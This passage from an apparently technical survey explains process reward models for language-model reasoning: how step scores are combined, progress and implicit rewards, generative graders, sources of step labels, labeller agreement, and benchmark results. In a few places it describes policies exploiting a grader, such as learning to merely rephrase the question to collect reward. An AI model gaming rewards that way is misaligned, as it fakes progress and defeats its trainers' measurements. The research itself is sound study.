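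The same team found strong evidence that the problem with Solution C matters in practice. They tested whether PRMs could locate the error in ProcessBench solutions that had a right answer but a wrong step. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on Math-Shepherd's data located the error in 3.8% of cases on average, compared with 38.2% for the same base model trained on the human labels from *Let's Verify Step by Step*. The two training sets also contain different problems and solutions, so the labelling method may not explain the whole gap.

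Zhang, Zheng and colleagues argue that a model trained on Monte Carlo labels is a value model, because it predicts how likely the solution is to succeed from the current step. A process reward model in the strict sense judges whether that step is correct.

### From step scores to a solution score

Developers often use a PRM to choose among finished solutions. In best-of-N selection, they sample N solutions from the policy, combine the PRM's step scores into one score per solution, and pick the solution with the highest score. The table applies four common methods of combining step scores to three invented solutions.

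| Step scores | Product | Minimum | Mean | Last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three steps at 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Ten steps at 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Ten steps at 0.95, except the fifth at 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.88 | 0.95 |

The product is slightly higher for the short solution, even though each of its steps has a lower score. In the last row, the one bad step lowers the mean only a little and doesn't affect the last-step score.

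If each score is the probability that a step is correct given the steps before it, the product of the scores is the probability that the whole solution is correct. *Let's Verify Step by Step* used the product for this reason, although using the lowest step score instead made little difference in its tests. Choosing the highest-rated of 1,860 solutions per problem gave a correct answer for 78.2% of problems with the product and 77.6% with the lowest score.

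Monte Carlo scores need to be combined differently, because each one already estimates the chance that the whole solution will succeed. If Solution A has soft labels of 0.75 for its first line and 1 for its second, their product is 0.75, while Solution C, with its single label near 1, gets almost 1. Multiplying therefore ranks C, which was lucky, above A, which is correct. Using only the last step's score puts them level, and a forecast of the final answer can't do better than that. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues found that the last step worked clearly better than the product or minimum for PRMs trained on Monte Carlo labels, and that the reverse was true for PRMs trained on human labels or another model's judgements.

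Some systems also judge the final answer separately. *PRISM* (2026) combines the balance of right and wrong steps with the verifier's judgement of the final answer. Solutions judged wrong score below 0.3 and solutions judged right score at least 0.5, so the step scores only affect the ranking within each group. Training doesn't require compressing the scores this way, but how the trainer adds them up affects how easily the policy can exploit them.

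### Scoring progress

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, argue that a step reward should measure neither correctness nor the chance of success, but the change in that chance:

$$A^{\mu}_t = Q^{\mu}_t - Q^{\mu}_{t-1}$$

Here $Q^{\mu}_t$ is the probability that a model $\mu$, called the prover, reaches the right answer when it continues after step $t$. The difference is the step's advantage, or progress.

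The pencil problem shows how the three possible meanings of a score come apart. Suppose the prover solves the problem half the time from the bare question:

| Step | Correct? | Chance of success afterwards | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| "There are three boxes of pencils." | yes | 0.50 | 0 |
| A1: 3 × 12 = 36 | yes | 0.75 | +0.25 |
| A2: 36 − 9 = 27 | yes | 1.00 | +0.25 |
| C1: 3 × 9 = 27 | no | 1.00 | +0.50 |

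The first line is correct but makes no progress, because it restates the question. Solution C's line makes the most progress, because it jumps straight to the right number. Progress rewards are no better than Monte Carlo labels at detecting lucky steps. Setlur and colleagues designed them to find right answers efficiently, not to detect luck, and argue that a model may need trivial or even incorrect steps along the way.

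They object that using the chance of success directly gives a step credit for the position it started from. In one of their examples, a search can keep only two partial solutions. One candidate step lowers the chance of success by 0.05 from a promising position, and another raises it by 0.20 from a weaker one. Ranking by chance of success keeps the first and discards the second. In training, when the reward was the chance of success under a strong prover, policies learned to only rephrase the question, because the prover could still solve the problem afterwards.

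The choice of prover matters. If the prover is the policy itself, the progress reward adds nothing, because standard training on outcomes already credits steps for their effect on the policy's own success. A very weak prover fails from everywhere and a very strong one succeeds from everywhere, so both show almost no progress at any step. Setlur and colleagues suggest a prover that samples $K$ solutions from the policy and keeps the best. If the policy succeeds with probability $Q$, this prover succeeds with probability $1-(1-Q)^K$. For a step that raises the policy's chance from 0.1 to 0.2:

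- With $K=1$ (the policy itself), progress is 0.10.
- With $K=4$, it is 0.25, because the chance rises from 0.34 to 0.59.
- With $K=32$, it is only 0.03, because the chance was already 0.97.

In their search experiments with a 2-billion-parameter model, $K=4$ did work best. Search with a PRM trained to predict progress was over 8% more accurate than picking whole solutions with a learned outcome model. A prover can also be weaker than the policy it helps. For a 27-billion-parameter policy, a 9-billion-parameter prover worked better than the 27-billion-parameter model itself.

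### Step scores from final answers alone

Estimating step labels by completion takes a lot of computation. A solution with ten steps and eight completions per step requires 80 extra partial solutions. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, avoid this cost with an implicit PRM, which learns only from whether each final answer is right. They begin with two copies of a language model. One, the reference $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, stays fixed. The other, $\pi_\theta$, learns to make the following quantity high for a solution $y$ with a right answer and low for one with a wrong answer:

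$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

The two probabilities are those that the models assign to the text of the solution, and $\beta$ is a scaling constant, 0.05 in most of their experiments. The log-probability of a text is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so this total splits exactly into one part per step:

$$r_t = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(s_t \mid x, s_{1:t-1})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s_t \mid x, s_{1:t-1})}$$

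A step scores 0.05 × log 2 ≈ +0.035 if the trained copy assigns it twice the probability that the reference does, and −0.035 if it assigns half.

The paper proves that the running total up to step $t$ is a kind of average of $r(y)$ over all the ways the reference model could finish the solution. It lies between the plain average, which corresponds to soft Monte Carlo labels, and the maximum, which corresponds to hard labels. Each step's reward is the change in this total, so it measures progress. However, the proof holds for any two language models, however badly trained, and $r(y)$ is the model's own estimate of the outcome. The step scores can therefore only be as good as what the model has learned from final answers, and that training treats Solution C as a success, like Solution A.

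On MATH, a benchmark of contest problems, implicit PRMs picked solutions better than the team's own version of Math-Shepherd, which took about 38 times as much computation to build. Adding Math-Shepherd's step labels to the training did not improve the results further. But choosing solutions with right answers is a different task from finding wrong steps. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues tested two later implicit PRMs on ProcessBench and found that both had an average F1 of about 31, compared with 56.5 for their own PRM trained on human labels.

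*Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui et al., 2025) turned the idea into a training method called PRIME, which updates both the policy and the implicit PRM during reinforcement learning. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), updating the PRM requires only outcome labels for the policy's new solutions, and the policy's advantage combines the PRM's step rewards with the outcome reward. Starting from a 7-billion-parameter model, PRIME improved the average on several reasoning benchmarks by 15.1% over the imitation-trained version. That comparison shows the effect of the whole reinforcement-learning stage, not of the step rewards alone.

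### Writing a critique before the verdict

All the PRMs so far turn a step directly into a number. A generative PRM first writes out its own check of the step and then gives a verdict such as "correct" or "incorrect". Developers can take the verdict as the score or use the probability of the word. If $q_{\text{yes}}$ and $q_{\text{no}}$ are the model's raw outputs for the two possible verdicts, the score is

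$$r_t = \frac{e^{q_{\text{yes}}}}{e^{q_{\text{yes}}} + e^{q_{\text{no}}}}$$

On Solution C, the critique gives the model room to work out what the 9 refers to before it commits to a verdict.

The simplest generative PRM is an existing model with a suitable prompt. In *Process Reward Models That Think*, Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) found this unreliable with the open reasoning models they tried. Changing a few words of the prompt could shift the F1 score on ProcessBench by three or four points. Some critiques repeated themselves until they reached the length limit, and in others the model solved the problem from scratch without judging the given steps.

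A small amount of training fixed most of this. The team asked a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview, to check solutions from the human-labelled dataset of *Let's Verify Step by Step*. They kept a critique only if it had the right format, stayed under a length limit and agreed with the human label on every step. They stopped at 1,000 critiques, covering about 8,000 step labels, and trained several models on them to produce ThinkPRM.

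The baseline was a standard PRM trained from the same base model on all 712,000 step labels in the dataset. ThinkPRM, trained on about 1% of the labels, beat it by up to 8 F1 points on ProcessBench. When the PRMs chose among many candidate answers outside mathematics, ThinkPRM also did better, by 8% on physics questions and 4.5% on programming problems. The physics test had 86 questions, so 8% is about seven questions.

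ThinkPRM used little training data, but this makes its training look somewhat more efficient than it was, because the base models had already learned to reason at length. A standard PRM makes little use of that ability because it has to produce its score immediately. ThinkPRM's training mainly taught the models to apply it to checking. The human labels still mattered. When the team required critiques to agree only on whether the final answer was right, they kept almost twice as many examples but got a substantially worse PRM.

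Khalifa and colleagues report three drawbacks of having the reward model write critiques: it takes more computation, scores bunch up near 0 and 1, and once the model has judged a step incorrect, it becomes more likely to reject later steps. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) addresses the bunching by using the model's probabilities for a range of possible scores. This method requires no extra training, and its scores can also serve as step rewards. A separate problem is that a written critique may not reveal the real reason for a verdict.

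### Asking one question per step

*Decision Models Are General-Purpose Process Reward Models* (Fan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) presents DM-PRM, a method that also needs no step labels or extra training for the grader. It uses Jev 1.13, a commercial model that takes yes/no questions about a situation and answers with probabilities. After an agent finishes a task, Jev receives the task and a log of every action and its result. For each step, it estimates the probability that the step made progress toward completing the task, given everything earlier in the log.

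The trainer compares each answer $p$ with the others from the same group of attempts:

$$c = \frac{p - \mu}{\max(\sigma_p,\ 0.1)}$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma_p$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's step scores. With a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.25, a step that scores 0.8 gets a credit of +2. The trainer multiplies the credit by a weight and adds the result to the step's ordinary advantage. The policy can therefore learn even from a group in which every attempt fails. Every attempt failed in 9 of the first 16 groups on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, and in 14 of 16 on WebShop, a simulated online shop.

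The team trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy with GRPO and with two variants, GiGPO and GraphGPO, that already derive step-level signals from situations that recur across attempts. The table gives success rates:

| Training method | ALFWorld, familiar rooms | ALFWorld, new rooms | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 66.3% | 63.7% | 59.1% |
| GRPO with DM-PRM | 90.0% | 92.9% | 72.2% |
| GiGPO | 86.3% | 86.6% | 66.1% |
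| GiGPO with DM-PRM | 91.3% | 93.5% | 69.6% |
| GraphGPO | 88.6% | 88.3% | 73.8% |
| GraphGPO with DM-PRM | 94.0% | 93.6% | 75.9% |

The gains over plain GRPO are very large for a grader that cost under $20 per ALFWorld run and took less than 2% of the training time. Gains over the other two methods are smaller and less consistent. With GiGPO, success on ALFWorld tasks that involve two objects fell from 81.1% to 67.8%. A possible explanation is that fetching a second object can look like repeating earlier steps, and Jev's ALFWorld question includes an instruction to count such repetition against the agent.

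As that instruction suggests, the method still needs some task-specific work. On WebShop, the untrained policy usually bought the wrong product, so purchases scored low and searches scored high. Using those scores directly as rewards would have taught the policy to search more and buy less. Fan and colleagues noticed this before training, so they compared each step only with others of its kind, such as purchases with purchases, using a hand-written rule to sort the steps.

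The last line of the log also shows whether the attempt succeeded, so Jev's answers partly reflect the outcome. Fan and colleagues supplied no step labels, but they do not know what data Jev's developers trained it on.

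## Whose judgement does a process reward model carry?

A PRM learns from step labels, so it picks up the labeller's knowledge and mistakes. Monte Carlo labels reflect the completer's failures and lucky recoveries. Labels also commonly come from people, who are expensive and often disagree about hard steps, or from stronger language models, which are cheaper but make errors that a developer may never notice.

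### The labels behind *Let's Verify Step by Step*

OpenAI published PRM800K, the best-known set of human step labels, with *Let's Verify Step by Step* in 2023. It contains about 800,000 labels on the steps of 75,000 solutions to MATH problems. A single model, fine-tuned from GPT-4, generated the solutions. The paper credits a team at the data company Scale and many unnamed labellers with creating the dataset.

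Labellers marked each step positive, neutral or negative. The instructions required a step to be correct, reasonable in context and limited to computations that were easy to verify, so a correct step that skipped several lines of algebra could be marked negative. A PRM trained on such labels may learn to penalize steps that are merely hard to check. The labellers knew the right final answer but had no reference solution, because OpenAI did not want to bias them toward one method.

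After a small first phase, OpenAI sampled many solutions to each problem, scored them with its current best PRM and sent labellers the highest-scoring ones with wrong final answers. In each of these, the PRM had presumably overrated at least one step. The team did this for ten rounds, retraining the PRM between them. As a result, only 14% of the labelled solutions reach the right answer, although 73% of the labelled steps are correct. Solutions with a right answer and a wrong step, like C in the pencil problem, can therefore make up only a small part of the data.

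Because labelling mostly stopped at the first wrong step, the data contain few examples of what a model should do after a mistake. Some models now correct their own errors, so *Beyond the First Error* (2025) also covers later steps and distinguishes those that build on a mistake from those that correct it. Language models did the labelling for that project, partly because long solutions take so much effort to label.

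OpenAI's researchers set the standard for the human labellers. To join the main phase, a labeller had to agree with the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time on 30 test questions. Further test questions, mixed in with the ordinary work, helped the team find and remove labellers whose work had got worse.

The PRM trained on these labels scored 78.2% on MATH, beating both majority voting and a reward model trained on final answers. On 234 questions from newer science and mathematics exams, it scored 72.9%, compared with 61.3% for majority voting and 63.8% for the outcome-trained model. The two reward models had learned from different solutions, so OpenAI also ran a controlled comparison with smaller models, in which step labels again did better. Human labels for that experiment would have cost too much, so the large PRM labelled the steps instead, an early example of one model labelling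 steps for another.

The 2023 labellers' views of a good step still influence newer PRMs because researchers continue to use PRM800K. *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* (2025) drew about 345,000 of its 400,000 training examples from the dataset, and Khalifa and colleagues used it to select the critiques for training ThinkPRM.

### How often do human labellers agree?

Labelling steps is expensive because the labeller has to follow the mathematics. *MathDebugger* (2025), a dataset of errors in synthetic mathematics problems and answers, took 30 graduate students and 10 reviewers two months and cost about $50,000.

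Even experts often disagree. The team behind *ProcessBench* asked people with doctoral-level mathematical expertise to find the first error in each solution. Three experts labelled each solution at first, and the team added up to two more until three agreed. The table shows how often the first three gave the same verdict:

| Source of problems | Solutions with an error | Solutions without an error |
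|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade school) | 66.7% | 95.9% |
| MATH (contests) | 59.4% | 91.9% |
| OlympiadBench | 52.8% | 85.0% |
| Omni-MATH (olympiads) | 47.8% | 80.1% |

Part of the gap between the columns arises because experts who all see an error must also choose the same step to count as agreeing. But agreement falls in both columns as the problems get harder. Overall agreement was also lower than in the table, which leaves out the roughly 30% of solutions that the team discarded, mostly because no three of the five experts could agree.

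The *ProcessBench* team gave its experts reference solutions because they hesitated so much on hard problems. OpenAI had deliberately withheld reference solutions from its labellers. A reference makes a hard step easier to judge, but it may also make an unfamiliar method look wrong. The *ProcessBench* team tried to limit this risk by telling the experts to check every step of the solution they were judging.

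Persuasive mistakes are harder to measure. In under 1% of cases, the experts found no error in a solution whose final answer was wrong. That figure probably understates the problem, because the experts could see the right answer. It also excludes any wrong steps they missed in solutions with right answers. PRM800K's labellers may have missed more, because they had no reference solutions and saw mostly wrong solutions that a PRM had rated highly.

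Annotators often disagree outside mathematics too. In *LSR-Ben* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), three annotators labelled each solution to problems in science and logic. If they disagreed, they read each other's reasons and could change their verdicts over two further rounds. All three then agreed on 72% to 92% of the solutions the team kept, depending on the subject. (The paper gives an overall figure of 76.4%, but its nine subject figures average about 81%.) The team discarded about 15% of solutions, including those that still had no majority verdict.

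Some disagreement comes from unclear criteria and is easier to fix. For *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), annotators judged whether whole responses, including the reasoning, were correct. Unanimous agreement rose from 61% to 75% after the team improved the instructions.

### Labelling fewer solutions

Active learning reduces the labelling needed by choosing the examples a model should learn most from. OpenAI used one form of this when it searched for convincing wrong solutions. *Let's Verify Step by Step* estimates, from a simulation in which the large PRM supplied the labels, that this selection made each label about 2.6 times as useful as a label on a randomly chosen solution.

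Duan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning*, select solutions to label by the PRM's uncertainty instead. Their system, ActPRM, has many scoring heads on one shared language model. It sends a solution to the labeller if, at any step up to the first predicted error, the heads' average score gives less than 95% confidence either way or the heads disagree by more than a small threshold. On a pool of 100,000 solutions, ActPRM matched the accuracy of training on the fully labelled pool while using half the labels. From a pool of just over a million, it sent 563,030 to the labeller.

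ActPRM and OpenAI's method target different mistakes. If ActPRM is confident about a wrong step, the labeller may never see it, and heads that share one language model may share its errors. OpenAI's method selects these confident mistakes for labelling, but it needs problems with known answers.

ActPRM also needs no human labeller, because a reasoning model, QwQ-32B, supplies the labels. Active learning reduced the number of labels needed, but the PRM still learned QwQ-32B's judgement.

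### Labels from other models

In the basic version of this method, a developer gives a capable model a problem and a solution split into steps, and asks it to find the first wrong step. The developer then trains a smaller PRM on the model's answers. *SCAN* (2025) describes this as distilling the large model's ability to detect errors.

A model can also write the errors. In *EVIGEN*, Li, Burre and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to check explanations of clinical predictions. GPT-4o-mini altered individual steps to introduce five types of error, and the checker learned to recognize them. This gives the developer a label for every introduced error without expert review, but the checker learns from GPT-4o-mini's invented errors, which may differ from real ones.

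Zhang, Zheng and colleagues at Alibaba's Qwen team compared the main sources of labels by training PRMs from the same 7-billion-parameter model. For the model-written labels, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct judged every step. The table gives the average F1 score on *ProcessBench*, followed by results on its hardest problems, those from Omni-MATH:

| Source of labels | Training solutions | Average F1 | Errors located (hardest) | Correct solutions accepted (hardest) |
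|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo, Math-Shepherd's data | 440,000 | 28.9 | 4.0% | 95.0% |
| Monte Carlo, Qwen's data | 860,000 | 40.1 | 12.1% | 54.4% |
| Model judge, Qwen's data | 860,000 | 46.5 | 22.3% | 95.4% |
| People, PRM800K | 264,000 | 56.5 | 29.8% | 86.3% |

The two middle rows give the cleanest comparison because they use the same problems and solutions. On the hardest problems, the PRM trained on the model judge's labels found more errors and rejected far fewer correct solutions. On grade-school problems, however, the PRM trained on Monte Carlo labels did better, with an F1 of 74.0 compared with 60.9. A completer rarely fails on easy problems, so its failures there are better evidence of a wrong step.

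Training on the human labels gave the best average with the least data, even though the labels covered only MATH problems. PRM800K differs from the Qwen data in other ways, including the model that wrote the solutions, so human judgement may not account for the whole advantage. When the PRMs were used to choose among eight solutions, however, those trained on Qwen's Monte Carlo labels picked right answers slightly more often than those trained on human labels, and none of the four beat majority voting.

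### Labelling against a reference solution

A weaker model can label steps more easily if it can compare them with a worked solution. In *SPARE* (Rizvi, Zhu and Gurevych, 2025), a model reads the problem, the reference solution and the solution it has to label, along with five examples of labelling. For each step, it writes an explanation, identifies the related parts of the problem and the reference solution, and then marks the step right or wrong.

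SPARE can accept a step that combines several lines of the reference or follows from the problem statement alone. If Solution A is the reference, the first line of Solution B ("12 − 9 = 3") matches nothing in Solution A, but SPARE can still accept it because the problem gives both numbers. Rizvi and colleagues designed the method not to penalize valid alternative routes, but their accuracy figures do not separate these routes from ordinary ones.

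On 56 MATH solutions that the team labelled by hand, SPARE labelled 76.2% of steps correctly and the Monte Carlo method 76.4%, but SPARE used fewer than half as many tokens. SPARE accepted most correct steps but let more wrong ones through. The Monte Carlo method caught most wrong steps but rejected more correct ones, probably because the 8-billion-parameter completer often failed on MATH problems even when the preceding steps were correct.

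Rizvi and colleagues acknowledge that the labelling model may pass on its own biases and that the labels depend on the quality of the reference. They used existing clean references and left noisy ones for future work.

### What a PRM inherits from its teacher

In the *ProcessBench* results, a PRM trained on a lenient model's labels was even more lenient than that model. On the hardest problems, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct located 36.6% of errors when it judged solutions directly. The PRM trained on its labels located 22.3% and accepted slightly more of the correct solutions. SPARE's PRMs were lenient too. The Llama version located 2.8% of errors on these problems and accepted 82.2% of correct solutions, although its small base model may explain part of this.

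A student model also tends to be limited by its teacher when the teacher is its only source of labels, but other evidence can raise that limit. Duan and colleagues describe the average F1 of their teacher, QwQ-32B, as an empirical upper bound. It scored 81.6, and their 7-billion-parameter student, ActPRM, reached 75.0. But the Qwen team's released 7-billion-parameter PRM scored 73.5, well above the 61.2 of the 72-billion-parameter judge that had checked its labels. That PRM also learned from Monte Carlo labels, which carry information from known final answers that the judge's verdicts lack.

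A PRM may also learn the preferences of the model that labels its training data. If a developer trains the policy on that model's solutions, the PRM might favour the policy's solutions partly because they resemble the model's own writing. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, measured a similar effect in general-purpose chat models. They trained student models on text from GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash or Llama 3.3, then had the same three models judge the students against each other.

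Their leakage score measures how far a student's win rate under its own teacher exceeds its average over two judges. If a student wins 60% of comparisons when its teacher judges and 40% when the other model does, the average is 50% and the excess is 20% of that average. The final score is the mean for the two students. For students of GPT-4o and Gemini built on Mistral-7B, the score depended on how closely the judge was related to the teacher:

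| Relation between judge and teacher | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The teacher had itself learned from the judge's text | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

The effect was close to zero for students of GPT-4o and Llama, even when each teacher judged its own student. Style and format seem to account for much of the effect where it did occur. In a later test, rewriting the answers to remove their style cut the score for the GPT-4o and Gemini pair from 17.5% to 9.0%. The judges could not reliably recognize their own students' writing, so asking a judge whether it knows the author would not reveal the problem.

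This is direct evidence of favouritism between related models, but it may overstate the risk for step rewards. The study did not include training or testing a PRM, and leakage was weakest on questions with definite answers, such as mathematics. Leakage was also much lower, at 5.2%, when students learned from a model's preferences between answers instead of imitating its text. Reinforcement learning with a PRM is closer to learning from preferences.

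The least well-measured risk is that models from one family can share blind spots, so that the policy writes a wrong step, the teacher approves it and the PRM learns to reward it. In the Qwen experiments, Qwen models wrote the solutions, completed them, judged them and served as the starting point for the PRMs. The human labels in *ProcessBench* provide an outside check, and the released PRM's good score against them suggests that shared errors did not dominate. But the benchmark does not separately count the errors that all the models missed.

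### Checking the teacher

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues reduced label errors with a consensus filter, which keeps a solution only if the Monte Carlo labels and the model judge agree on where the first error is, or that there is none. The filter kept about 40% of the 860,000 solutions. A PRM trained on these did clearly better than one trained on all the Monte Carlo labels and about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) also concludes that consensus filtering can make automatic labels more reliable.

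The filter removes examples on which the Monte Carlo labels and the judge disagree, regardless of which is correct. Monte Carlo labels show no error in Solution C, so the filter drops it from the training data if the judge notices the mistake. The filter also drops an unusual but correct solution that the judge wrongly rejects. This avoids a bad label, but the PRM never learns to accept that route. Even so, the released 7-billion-parameter PRM located the error in 53.9% of *ProcessBench* solutions with a right answer and a wrong step, compared with 38.2% for the PRM trained on PRM800K.

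Agreement between labellers is better evidence when they are less alike. *AudioProcessBench* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning about sound, used Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.5 Omni Plus as labellers because two models from one family might make the same systematic errors. The kind of human review an example received depended on whether the two models agreed.

People can also check a sample of the labels. This takes much less work than labelling everything, but the sample has to be large enough to include rare errors. For *SCOPE-RL* (2026), two experts with PhD-level training marked steps as useful or not, and the team compared their judgements with a model judge's. The model judge had also divided the solutions into steps, so the comparison could not detect mistakes in that division.

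For some reasoning, a formal tool can replace the teacher's opinion. *LeanPRM* (2026), for example, bases its step labels on the proof assistant Lean. This can remove many labelling errors, but the trained PRM still predicts verdicts instead of computing them as Lean does. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that any learned verifier, including a PRM, brings back the opacity and vulnerability to gaming that checkable rewards removed.

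### Rules have authors too

A programmer also makes judgements when writing a rule. Zhang decided that a solution could pass with 80% of its equations correct, and Yuan and colleagues decided that their Sudoku oracle should favour cells with only one possible digit. These choices affect every score, much as OpenAI's labelling instructions affected every label in PRM800K. But a programmer's choices are written in the code, while a labeller's are spread over thousands of labels.

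Some rules also depend on a model's judgement, as with R1-VL's key steps and the reference actions for Yuan and colleagues' customer-service tasks. A rule for grading medical evidence relies on labels that a language model wrote. The program compares steps with the model's reference exactly, but if that reference is wrong, the program will reject a correct step every time.

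## How accurately does each kind judge ordinary steps?

Researchers have measured the accuracy of PRMs far more often than the accuracy of rules. They usually collect a set of solutions, ask people to mark the wrong steps and count how often the grader's labels match. Most of these solutions are conventional, so the results do not show how accurately a grader judges unusual reasoning or the output of a policy that is learning to exploit the grader.

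### Finding the first wrong step

*ProcessBench* contains 3,400 solutions by twelve open Qwen and Llama models. Of these, 400 are for problems from GSM8K, and 1,000 each are for problems from MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Some models started a new paragraph for nearly every line and others hardly ever did, so the team used another model to divide the solutions into steps of similar size.

The grader must identify the first wrong step or report that there is none. For a PRM that outputs scores, the answer is the first step scoring below a threshold such as 0.5. Flagging a step before the first error counts as a failure, as does missing the error. A grader that locates 50% of errors and accepts 90% of correct solutions has an F1 of 64, while one that accepts every solution has an F1 of 0.

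The table gives some of the launch results from December 2024, with details for the hardest problems, which come from Omni-MATH. The last three graders are general language models prompted to write a critique.

| Grader | Average F1 | Errors located (hardest) | Correct solutions accepted (hardest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd's PRM | 31.5 | 14.2% | 73.0% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 42.1 | 14.0% | 41.9% |
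| PRM trained on PRM800K | 56.5 | 29.8% | 86.3% |
| GPT-4o | 61.9 | 45.2% | 65.6% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 71.5 | 55.7% | 68.0% |
| o1-mini | 87.9 | 74.8% | 91.7% |

The best general model beat the best PRM by more than 30 points. The team attributes this to the general models being able to reason before giving a verdict, while these PRMs had to score each step immediately.

The PRMs judge single steps better than the last column suggests, because wrongly rejecting one step fails an entire correct solution. Correct Omni-MATH solutions average 7.4 steps. If mistakes were independent, a PRM that accepts 41.9% of these solutions would wrongly reject about 11% of correct steps, and one that accepts 86.3% would wrongly reject about 2%.

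Skywork's results also depend on its threshold, which the team set on the grade-school problems. The best threshold for Omni-MATH would have raised the share of correct solutions accepted from 41.9% to 58.1%, while the share of errors located would have stayed at about 14%. A score that indicates a probable error on easy problems may therefore mean something different on hard ones.

Trained PRMs improved quickly in 2025, when ActPRM reached 75.0, but progress has since been slow. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) still found a Qwen2.5 PRM the strongest overall in its comparison. *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, November 2026) reported 75.8 for a 14-billion-parameter generative PRM that reads the whole solution, including the steps after the one it is judging, along with its own verdicts on earlier steps. The abstract gives the model's lead over strong baselines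 as 5.4 points, but its lead over GenPRM-7B, one of the paper's baselines, is only 1.5 points (75.8 to 74.3).

GPRM still scores well below o1-mini's 87.9. On Omni-MATH, GPRM located nearly as many errors as o1-mini (72.5%) but accepted only 78.3% of correct solutions. The paper's *ProcessBench* comparison includes no general model released after 2024, so the gap between trained PRMs and current general models may be larger.

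### Finding particular kinds of error

*ProcessBench* treats all errors alike. Song, Su and colleagues (2025), in *PRMBench*, tested for specific kinds. They took fully correct solutions from PRM800K and had GPT-4o rewrite them to introduce a chosen flaw, which produced most of the benchmark's 6,216 test cases. The flaws fall into three groups:

- **Simplicity:** redundant steps and circular arguments.
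- **Soundness:** false statements, contradictions between steps, rules that do not apply to the problem, and confident claims that are wrong.
- **Sensitivity:** missing conditions and subtly altered statements. This group also includes a set of different correct solutions to the same problem, which contain no wrong steps.

Five volunteers checked a tenth of the cases and judged over 92% of the changes correct and reasonable, so some of the labels are probably wrong.

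The benchmark's main measure, PRMScore, is the average of two F1 scores, one for recognizing right steps and one for recognizing wrong ones. In the pencil example, the reference matcher scores 67 on right steps and 50 on wrong ones, for a PRMScore of 58. The arithmetic checker scores 89 and 0, for a PRMScore of 44. Plain accuracy reverses this ranking, since the checker judges four of the five steps correctly and the matcher judges three.

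At launch, Gemini 2.0 Thinking and o1-mini shared the top score of 68.8, Gemini on the full benchmark and o1-mini on a sample of 394 cases. The best PRM, Qwen's 72-billion-parameter model, scored 68.2, and people scored 83.8. GPRM has since reached 74.6.

Many early PRMs accepted too many wrong steps. ReasonEval-7B accepted 95.5% of correct steps but caught only 21.2% of wrong ones, whereas GPT-4o accepted 82.9% and caught 58.2%. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) notes that detecting errors is generally harder than recognizing correct solutions.

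Two of the category results need careful interpretation. Open PRMs averaged 51.7 on simplicity, barely above the 50 expected from random guessing, but a redundant step can still be correct, so a PRM that learned only to judge correctness should accept it. They averaged 95.3 on the set of alternative correct solutions, but that set contains no errors, so a grader that accepts nearly everything would also score well.

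### Other subjects and harder problems

Newer benchmarks go beyond standard competition problems. *Hard2Verify* (2025), cited in *VeriBound* (Rahman and Alsharari, 2026), tests step-level checking on open-ended problems from frontier mathematics. Open-ended problems often have no single final answer for a grader to compare with.

*MedPRMBench* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a medical benchmark with a correct and a corrupted solution to each of 6,500 questions. Language models introduced the errors, and 86 physicians reviewed the results. On a sample of 5,763 steps, pairs of physicians agreed 84.7% of the time about whether a step was wrong.

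The table covers steps in the corrupted solutions. About 63% of these steps are correct, and the precision column follows from that share and the other two columns.

| Grader | Right steps accepted | Wrong steps caught | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74.3% | 79.0% | 86% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69.1% | 82.5% | 87% |
| QwQ-32B | 15.9% | 85.7% | 65% |
| Meditron3-8B | 96.4% | 9.7% | 64% |
| The benchmark's own PRM | 95.2% | 75.7% | 87% |

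QwQ-32B and Meditron3-8B have nearly the same precision, although QwQ-32B rejects almost every step and Meditron3-8B accepts almost every step. Neither is much more precise than accepting every step, which would give 63%. The measure from *Rate or Fate?* subtracts both error rates from 1. QwQ-32B scores 0.02 on this measure, so it would provide almost no training signal.

The benchmark's own PRM did best, but it was trained on 6,870 similar questions with errors from the same process. It caught 97.5% of altered numbers but only 68.8% of missing safety checks and 53.4% of missing prerequisites. Omissions may be harder to catch because the grader has to detect something that is not in the text.

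Accuracy in one subject doesn't guarantee accuracy in another. The best mathematical PRM in the team's transfer test detected only 31.7% of the wrong medical steps. The medical PRM transferred better to mathematics, although its training included no labelled mathematical steps. It scored 55.3 on *ProcessBench*, close to the 56.5 of the PRM trained on PRM800K.

Good step scores don't always help in choosing among whole solutions, either. Zheng, Wang and colleagues had three policies write 64 solutions to each question in two sets of medical exam questions. They gave each solution the score of its lowest-rated step and picked the solution with the highest score. This method did worse than a majority vote over the answers in five of six comparisons, and 1.6 points worse on average. This may be because picking the top score out of 64 favors solutions that the PRM overrates. Weighting the votes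 by these scores beat a plain vote by 0.2 to 1.1 points in all six comparisons, although only one gain was statistically significant after correction.

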